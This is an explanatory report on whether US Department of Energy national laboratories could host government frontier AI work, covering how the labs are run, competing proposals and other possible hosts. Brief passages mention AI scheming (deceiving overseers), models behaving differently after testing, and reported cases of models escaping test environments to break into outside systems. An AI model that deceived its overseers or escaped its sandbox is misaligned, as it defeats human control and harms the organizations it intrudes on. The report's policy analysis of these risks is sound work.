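# The US Department of Energy's National Laboratories as Hosts for Government Frontier AI Work

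## What the national laboratories are, and what hosting frontier AI could mean

The US Department of Energy's national laboratories are 17 research sites that the federal government owns and, with one exception, pays outside organizations to run. Their staff design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, operate particle accelerators and some of the world's largest supercomputers, and do research on energy, materials, physics and biology. The best known, Los Alamos in New Mexico, began as the secret wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

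The labs come up in debates about artificial intelligence because many people expect the work to go there if the US government ever builds or takes charge of the most capable AI systems. Judging that expectation requires knowing how the labs operate and being clear about what "the work" would include.

### The 17 labs

Three of the labs are weapons labs. Los Alamos and California's Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia, based mainly in New Mexico, engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. All three answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency that Congress set up inside the Department of Energy in 1999.

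Ten more report to the department's Office of Science: Ames, Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, SLAC and Thomas Jefferson. Some specialize (Fermilab in particle physics, Princeton in fusion), while Oak Ridge and Argonne work across most of the sciences and run very large public supercomputers. Other offices in the department sponsor the remaining four. Idaho National Laboratory works mainly on nuclear reactors, the National Energy Technology Laboratory on fossil fuels, and Savannah River on the cleanup of old weapons sites. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, in Colorado, was called the National Renewable Energy Laboratory until recently.

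The labs differ greatly in size. Ames had 306 full-time-equivalent employees in fiscal 2023, according to the fact sheets in *At a Glance* (2025), and spends about $68 million a year, while Sandia spends $4.8 billion. The table totals the department's figures for what each lab spent in fiscal 2025, from the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), and for what Congress and the president have budgeted since, from the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026).

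| Group | Spent, fiscal 2025 | Enacted budget, fiscal 2026 | President's request, fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weapons labs (NNSA) | $11.9 billion | $11.0 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Ten science labs (Office of Science) | $8.3 billion | $7.4 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Four labs with other sponsors | $3.5 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| All 17 | $23.7 billion | $21.4 billion | $23.0 billion |

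The spending column is not directly comparable with the other two because it includes $4.0 billion of work that other agencies and outside customers paid for, including $1.4 billion at Sandia. Very little of the outside money comes from business. Companies paid for less than 1 percent of the research at the three weapons labs in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D expenditures at federally funded research and development centers*. The request for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, would raise the weapons labs' budgets by about 27 percent and cut the other fourteen labs' combined budget by about 13 percent.

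Lab staff numbers are harder to pin down. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Overview* (2024) lists about 15,700 federal employees and more than 95,000 contractor employees, but the contractor figure includes workers at weapons factories and cleanup sites as well as labs. More than 30,000 of those contractor employees work on cleanup.

### Where the arrangement came from

In 1943 Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, set up a laboratory at Los Alamos with the physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, both of the University of California. The university ran Los Alamos under contract. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, and Union Carbide operated a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The government used contractors because President Roosevelt knew it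 had neither the technical nor the managerial capacity to do the job alone, according to Daniel Poneman, deputy secretary of energy from 2009 to 2014, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. After the war Congress argued over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the whole complex to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which kept the contractors. Congress broke up the commission in 1974, and the labs have belonged to the Department of Energy since 1977.

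### How a lab is run

Sixteen of the 17 labs are federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs. An FFRDC is a research institution that depends on federal money and works closely with one agency for decades, while an outside organization manages it and employs its staff. Gallo (2026) counted 41 of them across the government in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a study for the Congressional Research Service.

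Federal procurement rules allow an agency to set up a federally funded research and development center only for a long-term research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The center then gets access to government data, and to other companies' proprietary data, that a normal contractor would never see. In exchange, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. A tester of commercial AI models needs roughly this kind of access to company secrets under strict rules. But a lab that proposed to train its own general-purpose model would have to explain why private companies could not do it as well.

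The government owns a national laboratory's site and most or all of the facilities on it. Congress provides the money, and the sponsoring office in the department sets the lab's mission. The department signs a management and operating contract with an outside organization, which may be a university, a nonprofit, a company or a partnership. Stanford University runs SLAC, and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, runs Pacific Northwest. Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System, runs Los Alamos. The contractor hires the scientists and handles daily operations. According to *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, from the department's Office of Science, the government keeps the controls needed for security, safety and the prudent use of public funds.

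Contractors run all the national laboratories except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which the government operates itself, so lab scientists are usually not civil servants. A physicist at Livermore works for Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, and many of the federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. The department still cites recruitment as a main advantage of the model. Its *Office of Laboratory Policy* page says contractors can attract scientists who "likely would not work for a Government laboratory." The contractors' fees average under 3.5 percent of operating costs, and under 1 percent at the science labs.

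A contract term lasts up to five years, and the department often renews it. Battelle has held Pacific Northwest since the mid-1960s without competing for it. Argonne's contractor, UChicago Argonne, got another five years from October 1, 2026, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*. The department can also put a lab out to bid, as it did at Los Alamos, where safety problems under the previous contractor led to Triad's appointment in 2018. Critics pointed out that the University of California had belonged to both the old team and the new one. Changing contractors leaves a lab's site, equipment and mission in place, but it is slow and costly. In 2009 the department estimated that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million.

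Federal officials oversee all this from a field office at each lab. The offices are small compared with the labs they supervise. The one at Los Alamos had a budget of $18.6 million in fiscal 2026, against $5.1 billion for the lab. Poneman, the department's former second in command, wrote that its contractors work under some 14,000 federal officials "(at least theoretically!)". Since 2002 the department has relied more on the contractors' own monitoring systems, checking the information they produce instead of inspecting each activity itself.

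People have long disagreed about whether this is too much supervision or too little. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that hundreds of site-office employees were second-guessing routine decisions. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has listed the department's contract management as high-risk since the early 1990s, though since 2009 the listing has covered only large contracts and projects at the NNSA and the cleanup office. The current administration sides with the critics of red tape. In August 2026 it rewrote a set of operating rules to give scientists more time for research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) promises to keep safety and security standards rigorous.

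Labs also have some money to spend on their own ideas. In fiscal 2025 they spent $1.01 billion, a little over 4 percent of their costs, on 2,648 projects that their researchers had proposed. The department has to agree to each project before work starts. So a lab can begin a modest line of AI research without waiting for an order from Washington, but it can't make AI its main business on its own.

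### Some terms from AI

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. To train a model, engineers run an enormous amount of text and other data through a large cluster of specialized chips, which adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are the product of this expensive process, and they fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards.

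Alignment research is work to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Checking is a large part of it because a model can behave well during testing and differently afterwards. Government frontier AI work includes all government-directed training, storage, testing and use of the most capable models.

### Five degrees of hosting

"Putting AI in the national labs" can mean at least five things, which differ in how much of the work the government does itself.

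1. Lending land. The department lets a company build a data center on federal ground, often because there is power nearby or room to generate it. The company keeps control of the machines and of the models on them. In July 2025 the department chose four of its sites for data centers of this sort, among them Idaho National Laboratory and the Oak Ridge reservation. Lab scientists may have nothing to do with the models next door.

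2. Using company models. Lab staff use a commercial model much as any large customer would. In 2025 Livermore opened Anthropic's model Claude to about 10,000 of its staff. The weights can stay with the developer throughout, and being a customer does not give the government a say in how the company trains its next model.

3. Testing models for danger. Lab scientists probe a model to find out whether it could, for instance, help someone build a nuclear weapon. The weapons labs have an advantage here that is hard to reproduce, because the facts needed to judge whether a model's answer is correct may themselves be secret. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) describes AI models for nuclear nonproliferation work that the department considers critical for assessing the nuclear risks of outside companies' models. It also describes a testbed at Livermore where staff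 look for vulnerabilities in AI systems meant for the energy sector. Some testing needs the weights, but much of it needs only the ability to put questions to the model.

4. Holding weights on government machines. A copy of the model sits on a lab's own computers, possibly on a classified network, and the lab becomes responsible for guarding it. In January 2025 OpenAI and Los Alamos announced an agreement to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for scientists from all three weapons labs. The developer still does the training, so the government has custody of one version and depends on the company for the next.

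5. Training frontier models. Here the government supplies the chips, the data and the researchers, or directs a company's, and produces a model as capable as the best commercial ones. No lab has done this. Brookhaven has the closest thing to it, at least in organization: Bennet (2026), in *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*, reported in September that the lab would lead more than 150 organizations in building a model that simulates the electric grid. That is a large joint effort to train a model, but a specialized one, and it says little about whether a lab could match a frontier developer.

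A lab does not have to do these in order. It can hold weights without testing them for danger, or lease out land and do nothing else with AI. The Genesis Mission, the administration's program to speed up science with AI and the labs' computers, combines several of these activities.

Most of the disagreement over whether the labs should host frontier AI comes from people having different degrees of involvement in mind. Poneman's 2024 essay is an example. He rejects a simple "Manhattan Project" for AI because, he argues, the expertise, intellectual property and investment are all in private companies. Yet he wants the department to give those companies access to its supercomputers and scientists, use its experience guarding nuclear secrets to protect sensitive information, and help find the electricity. Whether he counts as a supporter of "AI in the labs" therefore depends on whether the phrase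 means training frontier models there or helping private developers.

The usual arguments also apply to only some forms of hosting. A shortage of AI chips at the labs is a serious objection to training a frontier model there, but hardly an objection to testing one, which takes far less computing. Experience in guarding secrets matters a great deal if a lab holds model weights, but hardly at all if it leases land in Idaho to a company that handles its own security.

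## The case that a government AI project would be placed in the labs

People who expect the labs to host a government AI project believe that Washington will eventually take charge of the most capable AI and that it would then turn to the Department of Energy. The best-known forecasts of a government project hardly mention the department, and the man who made the best-known argument for it thinks governments have already lost the chance to monopolize AI.

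### The forecast of a government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber "around 26/27", perhaps after an AI system helped novices make a bioweapon or officials found Chinese spies inside the leading AI companies. After that, he expected the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

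Much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning is about theft. He argued that no private company could protect its model weights from an all-out Chinese effort to steal them. Protecting them would take strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work inside rooms built for secret material, and guards for the data centers. He also thought that a technology with decisive military power should answer to an elected government rather than a chief executive, and that rival startups would rush through safety problems. He wasn't confident that a government project would handle those problems well, but he was confident that startups would do worse.

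None of this is specific to the labs, and Aschenbrenner never mentions the Department of Energy. He compares the project to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the big cloud providers. He comes closest to naming a place when he signs off with "See you in the desert, friends," in a chapter illustrated with a photograph of Oppenheimer and Groves.

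Five months later, the idea gained official backing from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China. In November 2024 the commission sent Congress its annual report, with a separate *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The commission stressed partnerships with companies but gave no specific funding plan, and it addressed its instructions for carrying out the program to the Pentagon.

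Two years later, no such project exists. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard of his forecasts updated in August, finds that he did well on technology and badly on politics. Developers built models that use far more computing on a single hard problem, and electricity became a bottleneck for new data centers. But the companies have not merged, Congress has not appropriated trillions, and the government loosened its export controls on AI chips, which he had expected it to tighten. His forecast came closest on the growth of ordinary defense contracting, such as a $200 million agreement between Anthropic and the Defense Department.

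Aschenbrenner's deadlines are still up to two years away, and September 2026 looked a little like the somber moment he described. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their products could threaten human existence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that members of both parties responded with new proposals and revived old ones. The proposals were mostly for testing, regulation and a mandatory "kill switch" rather than a government project. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. He is in office until January 2029, so he would probably have to change his mind for Aschenbrenner's forecast to come true on time.

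### Poneman's argument for the department

Poneman makes the fullest argument for giving the Department of Energy a central part in a government AI project, if there is one. He rejects a simple copy of the Manhattan Project, but he thinks the parts of the original that survive in the department suit AI in five ways.

The argument begins with contracting, which the department has relied on since the wartime project. This fairly answers the objection that civil servants could never build frontier AI, since contractors would do the work. The comparison with the wartime project is weaker on ownership. DuPont built a plutonium plant for the government, the plant's only customer, while frontier developers own their models and sell access to millions of people. The Pentagon also has experience hiring contractors, so that experience alone doesn't favor placing a project in the labs.

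The labs also have long experience with secrecy, which is directly relevant to Aschenbrenner's fear of theft. The department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and Poneman describes the habits as "deeply woven into DOE contractor culture." That culture matters here because AI researchers at a lab would mostly be contractor employees too. The labs have nonetheless had serious security lapses.

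Poneman's third asset is the supercomputers at Livermore, Argonne and Oak Ridge, which were among the fastest in the world when he wrote, and the scientists who built and run them. The staff have a good claim to have shaped modern AI computing. Tanya Das of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, writes in *Accelerating AI Sustainability and Innovation at the Department of Energy* (2024) that Oak Ridge researchers were the first to propose a supercomputer that used graphics processing units, the kind of chip developers now use to train most large models. They had one running by 2012. Department money also helped produce NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Das adds that lessons from Oak Ridge's Frontier machine went into the computer on which Microsoft trained ChatGPT. That seems to overstate Frontier's influence, since Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI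 in 2020 and Oak Ridge did not unveil Frontier until 2022.

Poneman recognized a weakness in this argument. The department traditionally built a new generation of supercomputers every six years, while Nvidia and AMD had moved to releasing new AI chips every year. He concluded that the labs would have to adopt what companies were inventing. His argument is therefore stronger for the labs' staff than for their supercomputers, however large those are.

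His fourth point is that a lab could work with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic while protecting each company's secrets from the others, which no frontier developer could credibly do for its rivals. Idaho National Laboratory already does this for several companies competing to design new nuclear reactors. It signs confidentiality agreements with each of them and keeps the teams of lab scientists apart. But this argument only supports a neutral lab. A lab that trained its own frontier model would be competing with the companies whose secrets it held, the kind of conflict that the federal rules on such research centers are meant to prevent. A merger like the one Aschenbrenner predicted would also remove most of the need for a neutral party.

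The last argument is about electricity. Poneman cites projections that data centers would go from 4 percent of US electricity generation to 9 percent by 2030, and says the department has the expertise and authority to help, above all by speeding up advanced reactors. He knows the industry from running Centrus Energy, which enriches uranium for reactor fuel, from 2015 to 2023. But "authority" is a little strong, since the department fully controls only its own land. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a separate agency, licenses commercial reactors, and states decide much of what utilities may build.

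Other possible hosts can match some of these assets, so the case depends on one department having all five. Even so, Poneman wants the department to be a partner to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others rather than to have sole control. He also wants directions from the White House and a comprehensive AI law modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

### What the department has asked for

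The labs had started making their own case before Poneman wrote. By August 2023 they were preparing to ask Congress for a potentially multibillion-dollar program of AI for science and security (Taylor, 2023, *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress*). In 2024 the department turned this into a formal proposal, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). Poneman credits Charlie McMillan, a former director of Los Alamos, with championing it.

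FASST was mostly a plan to use AI in the department's existing work. The department would prepare its huge stores of scientific data for training models, speed up research and regulatory decisions, and strengthen its care of the nuclear stockpile. Poneman also hoped it would help develop safety and governance mechanisms for AI. In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a companion bill, the *Department of Energy AI Act*, which would have provided $2.4 billion a year for five years but never became law. In November 2025 the department removed the office behind FASST from its organization chart, and the Genesis Mission has since replaced FASST as its main AI program.

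Officials' language became grander after the change of administration. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "the next Manhattan Project." Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program in *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*. He described a program to speed up science with supercomputers, AI and quantum computing, not a plan to build AGI.

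In 2025 the department also planned a Scientific Superintelligence Lab. The plan was much narrower than the name suggests, since "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. According to the department's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page as of November 2025, the lab would collect and clean data from all 17 national laboratories and use it to train models for particular fields of science. It would also explore building a "self-driving" laboratory, where machines run experiments with little human help. The models would be open source, so anyone could download the weights, which is very different from a secret project. The page listed a team of four, and its contact details still had "The Office of Placeholder" in place of an office name.

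The plan doesn't seem to have survived under that name. The same month, the department reorganized and created an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum under Gil, as FedScoop reported in *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices*. Some other offices appeared to have gone, according to McKenzie (2025), in *FYI science policy briefs*, but the department did not explain what each change meant. The lab's main aim, pooling the labs' data to build scientific AI, is now part of Genesis. The department was still using the word in October 2026, when it announced a round of Genesis grants for "Super Intelligence (SI) for science," bringing the first year's total to 297 projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the term doesn't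 indicate how powerful the systems are.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

A more direct proposal before Congress is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) introduced on September 29, 2025. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the secretary of energy would have to set up a program to test every AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Testers would look for dangers including weapons uses and "scheming," in which a system deceives the people in charge of it.

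Developers would have to take part and, on request, give the department their code, training data and model weights. A company that released a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill would not stop a company that complied from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

The department would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization." This is the closest any of these proposals comes to Aschenbrenner's project, but the bill would only require the department to study a takeover and would give nobody the power to carry one out. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill leaves open who would handle oversight permanently, but the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system within 360 days and could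 propose a new agency for it.

The bill does not name the national laboratories, but they would probably do much of the work, since it calls for classified testing by teams as skilled as sophisticated attackers and the department's technical staff are mostly at the labs. The bill provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News noted in *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The computing threshold in its definition could also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing, and the secretary could change the definition only if Congress passed another law.

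AI safety advocates mostly liked the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analyst at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI causing human extinction, praised the bill as a foundation for governing AI and found only small flaws. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and the committee had taken no recorded action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938*. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican on the committee, had cosponsored the bill in March.

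In September Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November election. In October Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, released her own AI framework, which also includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

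### How far each argument reaches

Some arguments for a government AI project extend to training frontier models, and others name the labs, but none does both.

| Argument | Degrees of hosting it supports | Where it would put the work |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Holding weights, training frontier models | An unnamed secure site, with Pentagon contracting as the model |
| The US-China commission's recommendation | Training frontier models | Companies, with Pentagon support |
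| Poneman on contracting | Any of the five | The labs, though other agencies use contractors too |
| Poneman on secrecy | Holding weights | The labs |
| Poneman on supercomputers and staff | Using and testing models, helping companies train theirs | The labs |
| Poneman on serving rival companies | Testing models, holding several companies' weights | The labs, if they stay neutral |
| Poneman on electricity | Lending land | Department land |
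| FASST and the Scientific Superintelligence Lab | Using models, training specialized ones for science | The labs |
| The Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Testing models, holding weights on request | The Department of Energy |

Aschenbrenner's forecast and Poneman's list of assets are not enough to conclude that the government would train frontier models at Los Alamos or Oak Ridge. That conclusion also requires assuming that a government taking charge of the AI companies' work would move it to the labs instead of guarding it where it already is, and neither man defends that assumption.

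## The case for other hosts: company sites, the Pentagon and spy agencies, or a new body

The government could take charge of AI by buying, testing and guarding models in the data centers of the companies that train them. US policy in 2026 has mostly taken this approach. Some people would instead give the lead to the Pentagon or to the National Security Agency (NSA), its codebreaking and electronic spying arm. Others want a civilian body that does not build weapons.

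### Leaving the work with the companies

The companies' first advantage is that they know how to build frontier models. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) placed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all private American firms, ahead on almost every assessment of general AI ability. Much of their skill exists only in their employees' heads, where a government cannot confiscate it. An engineer who has watched dozens of training runs, for example, can tell early that one is going wrong. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (jhallard) counts this tacit knowledge, and the difficulty of coercion, among the obstacles to a takeover. A government that moved a company's weights to Los Alamos would have a working model but possibly nobody who could build the next one.

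A takeover would also be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed to go public in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* (Wong and Shroff, the Atlantic, April 2026) cites legal experts who consider that a significant hurdle to full nationalization. At a trillion dollars, buying one company would cost about as much as 42 years of spending at all 17 national labs.

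The government also does not need to house a model to have power over it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government. One was Anthropic's Fable 5. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (Atlantic Council, 2026) argues that until Congress acts, developers can lose a flagship product with little warning.

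Most measures short of a shutdown are voluntary. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the government, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the testing, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government 30 days with an advanced model before releasing it. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump had called off a signing in May because he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead over China, according to Newsday.

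The fullest statement of this approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. The six are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, the parent of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Each company should run internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release.
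- An internal team should check that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the event but declined to sign, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

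The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials from the White House's AI task force met the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

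The national labs have no part in this. The companies choose and hire the auditors, and Stan names no Energy Department official among those at the December meeting. Mascellino lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats under the first layer, but not nuclear weapons, the subject on which the weapons labs have no real rival. A company could still hire a lab as its evaluator, but the terms do not require or encourage it to.

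The obvious weakness is that the overseer depends on the companies it oversees. Mascellino connects the accord's language about models hacking into systems to a run of company disclosures. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Defenders of private control can point to history. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't show that the calls are always wrong. Congress put the government in charge of atomic energy, and few people now wish it had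 left bomb-making to private companies.

### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

The Pentagon is already a large customer of the AI companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight of them to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Its budget is more than $800 billion a year, over thirty times what all 17 labs spend, and its staff would use the models in their work every day. If the aim of a government project is military advantage, putting it in another department adds a step between the builders and the users.

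The NSA has a narrower and possibly better claim because it specializes in hacking, which is among the most alarming abilities of recent models. Wong and Shroff reported that the cyber skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos rivaled those of state-sponsored hackers. Cryptography also came up at the December meeting, where the government repeated its assessment that the AI companies' recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat," as The Jerusalem Post reported. Few places outside the NSA have the mathematicians to make such an assessment.

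The makeup of the White House task force favors the same agencies. Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, alongside the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Neither account names anybody from the Energy Department. But the task force has no budget and no authority in law, as Stan notes. It has 120 days from October 15 to work out how the government should handle AI, and it has commissioned a risk report from the president's science advisers, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.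 Its answers are due in mid-February 2027 and could change who leads.

The Pentagon's treatment of one supplier, Anthropic, counts against it as a host. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The Pentagon wanted the company to change its terms, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. He reportedly suggested that the law would allow him to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

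He didn't use it. Instead, on February 27, 2026, he and Trump declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from government contracts. According to Dispatches, the ban also covered businesses that used Anthropic's products, and OpenAI quickly stepped in as a supplier. The legal basis for the original threat was doubtful. jhallard found it unclear how the act could have applied to an argument over terms of service. The government usually uses the act to make a firm fill its orders ahead of other customers' orders, but the Pentagon wanted a different contract, not faster service.

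The pressure on Anthropic came from the Pentagon, a customer that could blacklist it, rather than from a regulator, Congress or the Department of Energy. It didn't depend on who held the model weights. This is a good argument for choosing the Pentagon as host, since it is the agency most able to make companies do things. But the strongest argument against choosing it is that it was using that power to loosen Anthropic's restrictions.

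Because AI companies compete, Anthropic could say no to the Pentagon and stay in business, and the Pentagon could go to OpenAI. A single merged project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast would have left neither option. The dispute could also affect the national labs, since a ban on government contracts would, on its face, cover Livermore's use of Claude.

In The Atlantic, Wong and Shroff describe what they call "soft nationalization," which may matter more than the threat of seizure. The government gains influence through military contracts, appointments to company boards and federal officials placed inside the developers. According to Claw Times, their reporting rests on about a dozen conversations with former officials, policy experts and legal scholars, so it is better evidence of what insiders consider possible than of what the administration has decided. All three methods leave the work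 at the company's own sites. The Pentagon could therefore lead a government effort without hosting it, which makes its claim and the companies' claim much more compatible than they look.

### A civilian body

Supporters of a civilian body want models tested by an organization that neither sells AI nor has a military mission. CAISI is the natural place to start, since companies already send it unreleased models. It would have to grow a great deal, and Congress would have to give it the power to demand access, because developers can leave the present arrangement if they dislike it. However large it became, it would still need the labs' help on nuclear questions, because it would be hard to justify hiring weapons designers for CAISI when the labs already have them. CAISI and the labs already test models jointly.

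Some people want public institutions to build models as well as test them. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues for this on security grounds. According to Lockwood's notes for a critique of the idea, the paper uses "public AI" to mean publicly owned and operated cloud computing, data and model development, together with utility-style regulation. Security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, has proposed a milder version, an "AI Public Option" that private companies would have to match or beat to win business. Its post *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* gives the example of Apertus, a language model that Swiss public servants and university researchers built on a public supercomputer. The post concedes that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models.

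Apertus is an awkward example for advocates of a new body because, in the United States, the national laboratories are the institutions with public supercomputers and staff who know how to run them. An American equivalent would probably be built at Argonne or Oak Ridge, whichever agency was officially in charge.

Calls for public ownership of AI companies have become common, but ownership doesn't determine where the work is done. A government could own every share of OpenAI and leave each chip and employee where it is. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned other technology executives in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the developers (Fortune, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold shares in AI companies, which David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). In *No Bailouts,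 Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and wants the public to seize the companies. His complaint that the industry is embedding itself in the "Security State" suggests that he would not want the Pentagon to host the work.

### Whether AI is like the bomb

Much of the enthusiasm for the labs comes from comparing AI to the atomic bomb, which suggests that AI belongs with the people who look after nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), published on the day of the accord, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. It calls for more scrutiny of three parts of the analogy: who has the authority to act, what safety means in each field, and the Manhattan Project itself as a model.

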